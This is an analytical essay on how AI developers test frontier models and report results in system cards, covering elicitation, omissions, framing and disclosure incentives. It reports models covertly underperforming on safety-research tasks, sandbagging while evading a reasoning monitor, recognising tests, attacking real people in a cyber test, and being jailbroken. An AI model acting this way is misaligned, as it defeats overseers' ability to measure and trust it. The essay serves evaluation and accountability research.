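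- **Anthropic** had published only "before" results, from a "low-refusal" model that it did not clearly define. It now uses helpful-only models for its weapons tests, and its card for Mythos 5.2 also covers safeguards and resistance to malicious instructions, as Mowshowitz's review shows.
- **Google** had published only "after" results for Gemini 1.5. It now reports detailed capability tests, but the Future of Life Institute lists no helpful-only version among its methods for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Refusals may therefore still lower some scores.
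- **Meta** had offered one vague sentence about Llama 3.1. For Muse Spark, it rated the chemical and biological risk as "high" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them.
- **Alibaba and DeepSeek** had published basic "after" results and nothing, respectively. The institute found no tests of dangerous capabilities for either company's 2026 model.

One objection to publishing "before" scores is that attackers could use them to identify the model most worth breaking into. Bowen and colleagues partly address this by asking for less detail in public reports. They want companies to disclose at least whether a model exceeds a threshold set in advance, and government institutes to get access to the model without safeguards.

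### The version tested and the version released

Developers often keep training a model while they test it, and each saved version, or checkpoint, can behave differently. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the versions they had put through their final round of framework tests. Google DeepMind modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round but described all the changes in its documentation. That disclosure counts in its favour, because readers at least know that the scores belong to an earlier version. But they can't tell from a description how the modified model would score, since even modest training can change what a model refuses.

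Late changes can also make a model safer. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted what GPT-6.2 Astra refuses after seeing that the model's resistance to jailbreaks had fallen. A rule against changing a model after testing would discourage such repairs. A better rule would require the developer to repeat the tests that the change could affect.

Models can change after release too. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than those it launched. Two cards can therefore give different scores for "GPT-5.6 Sol" and both be correct.

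### How developers compare, and why they might test gently

The Future of Life Institute also recorded which elicitation methods each company disclosed. For five of the nine developers it found at least one:

| Developer and model | Attempts and computing | Tools | Version with fewer or no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Ten trials per hacking puzzle; longer reasoning in most weapons tests | Biology, search and software-testing tools | Weapons and AI research |
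| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Up to 12 attempts at hacking puzzles and 4 at protein tasks | Hacking tools, web browser and graphics processors | Biology and cyber, for outside researchers |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Deep Think mode | Command line, Python and METR's research software | None listed |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Up to 30 attempts at hacking puzzles | Command line, Python and biology software | Weapons and social engineering |
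| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None listed | None listed | Several dangerous capabilities |

The Future of Life Institute found no such methods at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Its July 2025 table listed none for Google DeepMind or Meta either, so those two have become much more open in a year. But a long list of methods doesn't prove that a test was hard, because a company can supply a tool that works badly or allow 30 attempts with a poor prompt.

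Developers have a reason to test both capabilities and safeguards less rigorously. A model looks less able to do harm when it gets few attempts and no tools, and its safeguards look stronger when testers try only a few crude attacks. Either result makes release easier, and less rigorous tests also cost less.

The pressure is weaker when the dangerous skill also helps sell the model. Customers pay for models that find software flaws, which gives a developer a reason to elicit cyber abilities fully. OpenAI did so with Astra even though the result put the model in the company's highest risk category. Few customers choose a model for its knowledge of how to make a pathogen, so a high score on that skill has less commercial value.

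The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to minimize under-elicitation and to match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. The second requirement is especially useful for judging a published score. If a criminal group could make a thousand attempts, a test with one attempt is too weak, however carefully the developer ran it.

### Models that recognise a test

A developer controls the attempts, the tools and the version it tests, but has much less control over whether the model detects that it is being tested. A model that does may behave differently than in real use.

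The evaluator Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra in six environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. At one high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

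A model can also recognise a test without saying so in its output. Anthropic therefore examines its models' internal activity, and a second model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post's main objection is that Anthropic offers little estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on behaviour. The criticism is fair, because a reader who knows only that awareness is common can't tell how far to adjust the results.

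Models that think they are being tested may behave better or worse than they would in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, possibly because they treated the test's obstacles as part of a puzzle. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so such tests may rank models correctly even when the rates they measure are wrong.

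On the simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Test awareness could have explained the improvement, since Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. The awareness Astra expressed therefore doesn't explain its better record, though unexpressed awareness still could.

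Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour. During a cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model claims to believe that nothing is real.

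Capability tests can understate what Astra can do, because it is able to do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told it to underperform on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the sabotaged answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Astra was following instructions in that experiment, but it has also underperformed without being told to. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model met about 10% of the hidden requirements when a coding task appeared to be safety research, and about 16% when a matched task appeared to be capabilities work. Marcus Williams, also quoted there, sees no evidence of a strategy. He suggests that the model treats the tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. If so, it might also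 give half-hearted answers to questions about viruses. Counting refusals as correct answers would not fix the score then, because a half-hearted answer doesn't look like a refusal.

Evaluators try to detect all this by reading a model's reasoning and watching its actions, but that evidence is getting worse. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. This lowers the value of any self-reported result, even from a developer that tests as hard as it can and publishes everything. The developer can still report accurately what its model did in the test, but it has less evidence that the model was trying its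 best or would behave the same way elsewhere. Having outside evaluators run the test would not solve this, because they have the same difficulty.

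## What is published, withheld or given prominence

A developer that tests a model well can still publish its report late or not at all, omit a result or the details a reader needs to judge it, or frame a result too favourably. These practices need different remedies. A deadline would address lateness without making a vague report clearer, and requiring longer reports could make an unfavourable finding harder to spot.

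### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public "preview" in late March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson said that the model had been tested before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Google published a six-page card on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Google said that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

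Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) sets out the schedule behind this position. Google planned to publish one detailed technical report per model family, after general availability, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. The longer report came out on 27 June, about three months after the preview. Google's defence therefore depends on whether a preview counts as a release. Customers can tell from the "preview" label that the product may change, but the label doesn't limit what a malicious user can do with the model in the meantime.

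In August 2025 British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust over its delay in reporting its safety tests. Google answered that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). This did not address the complaint, which was about reporting the tests rather than carrying them out.

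OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a separate system card for GPT-4.1, which it launched on 14 April 2025. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", as quoted in *Lacking AI safety net, some powerful models come with trust issues*. Two days after the launch, it published a card for o3, a stronger model. OpenAI's reasoning is sound in principle, because a model weaker than one already tested adds little danger. But GPT-4.1 outperformed some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, especially in programming, according to AllSides (2025). OpenAI also decided for itself which models counted as frontier models, and it could have published the few scores that supported that judgement.

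xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its rival Anthropic, wrote that Google and OpenAI at least did something to assess safety and document their findings, while xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, called it "false" that the company had run no tests of dangerous capabilities. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reports both statements. Hendrycks may well have been right, but without a card nobody outside xAI could check.

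xAI published its first model card in August. That month it also disclosed that Grok 4 might have dangerous abilities in biology and needed safeguards, as Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, recounts in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). By then the public had been using the model for weeks. This is the main cost of a late card: outsiders learn about a danger, and about the protections against it, only after the period in which they could have raised the alarm.

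Google has since become quicker to publish. It released a *Frontier Safety Framework Report* for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the same month as the model. In May 2026 it published a model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a faster and cheaper model. In October 2026 it published a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a 217-page safety report.

A newer gap is that system cards may not cover every variant of a model. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, but its system card covered only Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) report in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that they came across the problem after accidentally spending $6,000 running biology tests on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. They found no OpenAI safety results to compare with GPT-5.2 Pro's notably high scores.

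Mahajan and his co-author first treated GPT-5.4 Pro as a separate model, then corrected the post after readers pointed out that it is probably Thinking with extra computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes that generation's "pro" version this way. OpenAI did not repeat most tests on GPT-5 Pro, explaining that the results for Thinking were strong proxies. It did repeat biology tests, because extra computing power can raise scores and the model was already close to the "High" threshold. Mahajan and his co-author found no such results for GPT-5.4 Pro.

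OpenAI's reason is plausible for many tests, but not for biology, where OpenAI itself makes an exception. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected to the same practice with o3-pro, arguing that the term "system card" exists because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". A rule that requires a card for every new model could easily fail to cover a more powerful setting for an existing one.

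### Missing results

Outsiders rarely learn of an omitted result, but developers sometimes mention a test without giving the score. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic named attacks on simulated networks among its key indicators of catastrophic cyber risk. For one set of three networks, it reported only that the model generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Stein-Perlman points out in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three. Opus 4 may therefore have passed all three, yet Anthropic concluded that it had ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities.

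In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes a similar statement from Google's short card for the model, that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". This tells readers that the model passed, but not what it scored or what would have counted as a failure.

A developer can also leave out a caveat it gave in an earlier report. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that one set of laboratory-biology tests had become saturated and could no longer rule out danger. Stein-Perlman notes that in its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic described the models as below the threshold on those tests and did not repeat the warning. Readers who did not know about the earlier warning would have found the result more reassuring than Anthropic had recently considered it.

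### The STREAM comparison

Most of what developers omit is context for their scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover the test's purpose, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's results, comparison with people, and interpretation.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers, who helped create the standard, scored each test on each applicable criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Two of them usually scored a test separately, and all three then settled disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

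| Report | Published in 2025 | Criteria at least partly met | Something it included | Something it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 16 April | 11 of 20 on a test of laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 on long biorisk questions | How OpenAI had changed the protocol test | What its choice of an easier virology format meant for the scores |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 22 May | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Thresholds for individual tests | An example from its private test of 33 bioweapons questions |
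| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Margins of error for the virology scores | Scores of human experts |

Missing details could change a reader's conclusion. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology questions, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio used its harder recommended format, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned that the easier format might hide differences between strong models.

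Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, which the model beat on three of six tests and roughly matched on the other three. The virology comparison somewhat favors the model because the experts took the harder format. Even so, readers of the original chart could see that Gemini was improving but not that it had reached expert level.

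None of the three reports included:

- an example question from a test
- a full account of how the developer elicited the model's abilities
- the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

Omitting how a model was elicited can matter a great deal. Stein-Perlman notes that Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. Anthropic measured Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on part of METR's RE-Bench, although METR had got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Without more detail, readers can't tell whether METR had used a better method or just a different one.

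Reed and colleagues measured how much the companies reported, not how well they tested. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke a rule. The comparison also covers only one kind of test in one area of risk. But the researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of their time. Other companies had published nothing, or too little to compare.

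No later study seems to have applied STREAM to the 2026 cards, although its creators asked for repeats. Some gaps have narrowed. For example, OpenAI now prints alarm thresholds beside many of Astra's biology scores, so readers can see roughly what results would have worried the company. *Evaluation Cards*, a later proposal for standardised reporting, treats STREAM as one of several earlier frameworks and adds shared descriptions of benchmarks and a tool for monitoring what developers report.

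Evidence on the overall trend is mixed. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which looks at how developers report outside audits, cites analyses that found a decline in quality. Cards have become longer, but the extra pages may cover new topics instead of adding the details that earlier cards lacked.

Developers often publish less detail about models that anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had fields about safety. But developers often gave only general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without describing a test or a failure they had seen. More popular models did not have fuller documentation,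 so demand from users doesn't seem to improve it.

### High scores and reassuring verdicts

In 2025 Stein-Perlman criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for mostly not explaining how their test results supported the conclusion that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. The companies had published the results, many of them strong.

His example from OpenAI concerns biology. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that neither model reached the "High" threshold. Yet o3 did so well on one of four biology tests that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI did not explain why these scores put o3 just below the threshold rather than above it, or what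 result would have changed its conclusion.

Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. That partly answers him, because it fits the claim that earlier models were close to the threshold. But readers still had no result that showed whether o3 was below it.

The other two companies left similar gaps. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently or completely help with the critical stages of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended red-teaming but published only scores on six multiple-choice tests. Anthropic stressed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which it had decided to treat as potentially dangerous, but this comparison does not rule out that Sonnet 4 is dangerous too.

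A commenter on the post defended the companies' high standard of proof, arguing that benchmarks don't require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes, so a model could beat experts on a quiz and be of little use in a laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives this argument some support, since mid-2025 models made no significant difference to novices' laboratory work. A company that relies on this argument should say so in its card and name the evidence it would count as a sign of danger instead of quiz scores. The commenter could not see why, on this view, Anthropic treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently.

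After the companies accepted that their best models might be dangerous, the gap in published evidence shifted to their claims about safeguards. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their filters were fairly robust. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its filters. xAI said it had "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

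### Framing in the cards of 2026

Framing is harder to document than an omission because the facts are published and the dispute is about their emphasis. Three framing habits are common enough to check for.

A developer can report an absence of evidence without describing how hard it looked. If a model deceives nobody in 30 trials, its true rate of deception could still be 10%, since a model with that rate would get through 30 independent trials without deceiving anyone about 4% of the time. After 300 trials without deception, the corresponding limit is about 1%. A developer could write "no evidence of deception" in both cases. Similarly, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant uses "comparable" for any difference that was not statistically significant, so readers can't tell from the word alone how large a difference the tests could have missed.

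In the card for Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, Google said it could not rule out that the model had reached several of its risk thresholds, according to thezvi. An inconclusive test can support either wording. A developer that writes "no evidence of" presumes the model is safe until a test shows otherwise, while "cannot rule out" means the developer still has to show that it is safe. Margins of error would help readers interpret both. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions.

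Developers also often compare a new model with an earlier one. Readers can use this to spot a decline, but not to judge whether either model is safe enough. The developer also chooses which earlier model to use. thezvi argues that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always won, most clearly on sycophancy. For example, suppose a new model flatters users in 12% of cases, one older model in 15% and another in 10%. The developer can truthfully report an improvement by leaving out the last figure. Google may have had practical reasons for its choices, but it could have avoided the suspicion by using the same older models throughout.

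The third habit is writing a summary that sounds more reassuring than the detailed results. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined this in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* highlights the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It also reports weaker resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, and worse handling of self-harm. The researchers say that Anthropic disclosed these declines "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable ones.

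The criticism is only partly fair. Anthropic's two-page summary mentions declines in how the model responds to people discussing suicide and self-harm. On hidden instructions, it describes the model as broadly comparable with its predecessors and cites a record result on a Gray Swan test, so the verdict depends on which test a reader considers most important. But the summary leaves out the sevenfold increase. It calls the model's behaviour "roughly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 4.8, and the section on the institute's alignment tests begins on page 129. Simula's article doesn't give the underlying rates either, and a sevenfold increase from a very low rate may matter little. Readers could have judged its importance if the summary had included both rates.

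The same card upset many users by disclosing a safeguard that reduced Fable 5's performance on some advanced AI development work without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, complained that Anthropic had buried the disclosure in the card and presented the safeguard purely as a safety measure. Anthropic argued that it did not want to speed up rivals whose models might have weaker protections, but it also noted that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models. One heading in the card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", which suggests they also had a commercial purpose. Two days after publication, Anthropic revised the card to describe a new version of the safeguard, in which an Opus model takes over and users of Anthropic's apps are told.

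Some developers put unfavourable findings first. In the Mythos 5 summary, Anthropic called its conclusion that the model stays below the threshold for novel weapons "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In the Mythos 5.1 summary, Anthropic acknowledged that incidents during cyber tests had made it less certain. For the earlier Mythos Preview, thezvi reports in *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic warned that its best-aligned model so far can also be the one whose failures are most dangerous.

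OpenAI was likewise open about Astra's "Critical" cyber rating, but hacking skill also helps sell a model, so this is weaker evidence of candour than admitting that a model handles self-harm worse than before. Much of the concern about Astra also came from reports suggesting that it does part of its reasoning in internal calculations that produce no readable text (Rediff, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns*, 2026). Safety researchers feared that this would make the model harder to monitor, and OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was working to preserve monitoring.

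### The argument for withholding

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything: details can help attackers, published tests leak into training data, and some methods are trade secrets. The table shows how much withholding these reasons justify.

| What the developer leaves out | Reason that could justify it | What it could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers about making weapons | Attackers; leaks into training data | The number and type of questions, how experts checked them, and one redacted example |
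| Working jailbreaks | Attackers | How often they succeeded and how long testers took to find them |
| Prompts and tools used for elicitation | Attackers; trade secrets | An outline, with an outsider's confirmation that the method was sound |
| How the company divides its computing power | Trade secrets | Rounded or delayed figures |
| Scores and expert baselines | Attackers, in rare cases | At least whether the model crossed a threshold set in advance |
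| The entire card, for several weeks | None of the three | The card, without the sensitive details |

**Help for attackers** is the strongest reason to withhold information. ISED warns that publishing jailbreak tests in full would give the public a step-by-step guide to misusing the model. It recommends withholding hazardous datasets too, but sharing how the evaluator built and checked them. OpenAI had a similar reason not to disclose the two previously unknown software flaws that Astra found until the maintainers could fix them. But this risk doesn't justify hiding how many questions a test has or that a filter exists, since users will discover the filter when it blocks their requests.

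**Leaks into training data** can ruin a test, because a later model may have memorised the answers. ISED therefore suggests withholding a large share of the questions, ideally by leaving them with an impartial outside organisation. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single example carries much less risk than publishing the whole test. The risk of leaks is never a reason to withhold the score, and it becomes a weaker reason to withhold the questions once a developer retires the test, although they may still be too dangerous to publish.

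The argument about trade secrets applies least to test results. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, which covers models that companies use in their own research. Figures on computing power could reveal a company's strategy, and a description of its workflow could help a rival copy it. They suggest publishing summaries, delaying some information and giving the rest to regulators in confidence. They acknowledge that none of these measures can fully protect a company whose practices look bad. Such exposure would harm the company, but if embarrassment justified withholding, developers could leave out the findings that the public most needs.

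### Redaction and private disclosure

Redaction works best when readers can see what is missing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators state whether redactions affect their conclusions. It notes that METR removed some supporting context from its Frontier Risk Report without marking each omission, so readers could not tell where the gaps were. A detailed report takes longer to prepare and is more likely to expose a weakness or a business secret. A short summary reduces these risks, but outsiders can't assess the evidence behind it.

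A developer can privately give a few people more information than it publishes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, the developer gives them only statements about its own tests, including any conflicting results. At the highest, it gives them full internal reports and transcripts. The developer can redact sensitive material that isn't central to the results, or restrict who sees the riskiest reports. STREAM also allows for withheld information. Reed and colleagues counted a detail as reported if the developer withheld it for security reasons and a third party vouched for it.

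The public then has to trust the third party, often with little basis for doing so. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods. Private review also means that fewer experts examine the evidence, which matters because evaluators often work under severe time pressure before a release.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows that evaluators with private access may still be unable to check a developer's fixes. After six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified serious cyber jailbreaks. But the institute could not properly test that version, according to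 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Readers therefore had only OpenAI's account of the fix, although they had an independent account of the jailbreak itself.

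## What can be inferred when a developer says nothing

When a system card leaves out a result, readers may learn something from the omission. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s: what buyers should conclude when a seller knows how good a product is but doesn't tell them. In the simplest theory, buyers assume the worst, so sellers reveal everything. AI developers don't reveal everything, and the reasons help show which omissions should worry outsiders.

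### The argument for full disclosure

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a single seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or silent but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". They should assume that a box without a label is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and prints the true number.

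A developer's silence can suggest that its safety results are poor, because developers with good results gain by publishing them. Suppose that the safety of AI models is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that at first only developers with models above 0.9 publish their results. Outsiders would assume that each silent developer's model is at 0.45, the average of the rest. Every developer between 0.45 and 0.9 would then look better by publishing. Once they do, the average of the silent group falls to 0.225, and more developers have a reason to publish. This continues until only the worst has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains it with students deciding whether to reveal their grades. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, also concluded that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

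Grossman's argument applies to vague statements as well as to silence. Google reported only that Gemini 4 Argon's red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". By Grossman's reasoning, readers should have assumed that the model only just passed, because a developer with a wide margin would have gained by publishing it.

Several conditions have to hold for the argument to work:

- The developer has a result, and outsiders know that it has one.
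- Publishing costs nothing.
- Whatever the developer publishes is true, and outsiders can check it.
- Outsiders agree on which results are better, and they reward developers for them.
- Outsiders notice when a result is missing and think less of the developer.

Grossman wanted to know what a disclosure law would add to a law against lying, so he assumed that sellers tell the truth. Under these conditions, the disclosure law would add nothing.

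### Where the conditions fail for AI developers

Published details can help attackers or rivals, and even a small loss from publishing stops the unravelling before every developer publishes. In a 1983 model by Verrecchia, a firm publishes only if the gain exceeds the loss. Suppose that loss equals 0.1 on the safety scale. Developers below 0.2 then stay silent, and outsiders rate each of them at 0.1, the group's average. A developer at exactly 0.2 would gain 0.1 by publishing, which only offsets the loss.

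The silent developers in this model are still the least safe, but only because the model assumes that disclosure is equally burdensome for every developer. In practice the burden varies, and outsiders can't see how large it is. A developer may just be short of time, which the forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* gives as one likely reason why most unpublished safety research stays unpublished. A developer may also exaggerate the burden. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that claims about trade secrets, or about people gaming a system, can shield strategic behaviour that harms the public.

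Legal liability can discourage or encourage disclosure. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that, without legal protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. But *Damages and Materiality* (2024) presents a model in which higher damages can make a firm switch sooner to full disclosure. These can both be right, because a company's incentive depends on whether it expects lawsuits over what it publishes or over what it withholds.

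Grossman's argument also depends on claims that a buyer can verify, such as the weight of a diamond. He excluded claims like "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which are too imprecise to check. A developer's statement that its safeguards are "robust" is also too imprecise. A benchmark score is more precise, but outsiders often can't reproduce the conditions behind it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI firms might manipulate the information they share, much as financial firms tend to game regulators' stress tests. A developer that can get a good score from a weak test can publish that score instead of staying silent.

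A more basic difficulty is that Grossman ranks products by what buyers will pay for them. A high hacking score may attract customers but alarm everyone else, so it isn't clear whether a high score is good news. Most people who would suffer in a biological attack are not the developer's customers, so they can't punish the developer by paying less. Even if everyone assumed the worst about a missing biology result, the developer might lose few sales.

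Rivals may also take a developer's silence as a sign of strength. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race in which firms' internal capabilities become visible only after a lag. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the two firms to keep to a slower pace. This is relevant to Anthropic's pledge to delay development, which applies only when the company has good evidence about its competitors. But these models concern hidden progress, not hidden test results, so they don't predict what a developer will leave out of a system card.

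### How people respond to missing information

People also tend to be too trusting when information is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders decided whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate.

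Readers of system cards get little feedback of this kind, because a hidden result may never become public. A column on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, studied a simulated market for AI systems. Participants made decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could delegate each decision to an AI system from a pool of ten that included some poor ones. Participants who saw no information about quality used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when poor systems were common. Showing only each system's accuracy helped participants avoid poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems.

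Participants who saw both quality scores still delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Since the researchers decided what each group saw, the experiment doesn't show how people interpret a company's choice to withhold something. It does suggest that one comparable figure can be useful even when the information is incomplete.

Specialists can look for gaps on the public's behalf, but this takes work. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) presents a formal model in which commentators either spend resources investigating a developer's claims or risk giving bad advice. To notice a missing result, a commentator has to know which tests the developer could have run and what its earlier cards contained. Mahajan and his co-author noticed the missing results for GPT-5.2 Pro only by accident.

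### When outsiders don't know whether a test exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it wouldn't hurt their firm in its product market. His explanation, as Smith presents it, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, also found that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure. When a test is missing from the card for Larch, the invented model, readers likewise can't tell whether the developer never ran it or hid the result.

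An example shows how suspicious those readers should be. Suppose the safety of 100 developers' models is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half of the developers, chosen at random, have a test result that reveals how safe their model is. Publishing is free and published results are always truthful, but a developer without a result can't prove that it has none.

A developer with a result will publish if the result is better than what outsiders assume about silent developers. There is therefore a cutoff, T, below which developers hide their results. A developer exactly at the cutoff gains nothing either way, so T must equal the average safety of everyone who is silent. The silent developers are:

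- 50 that have no result, with an average safety of 0.5
- 50 × T that are hiding a result, with an average safety of T/2.

Their combined average gives the equation:

T = (50 × 0.5 + 50T × T/2) / (50 + 50T)

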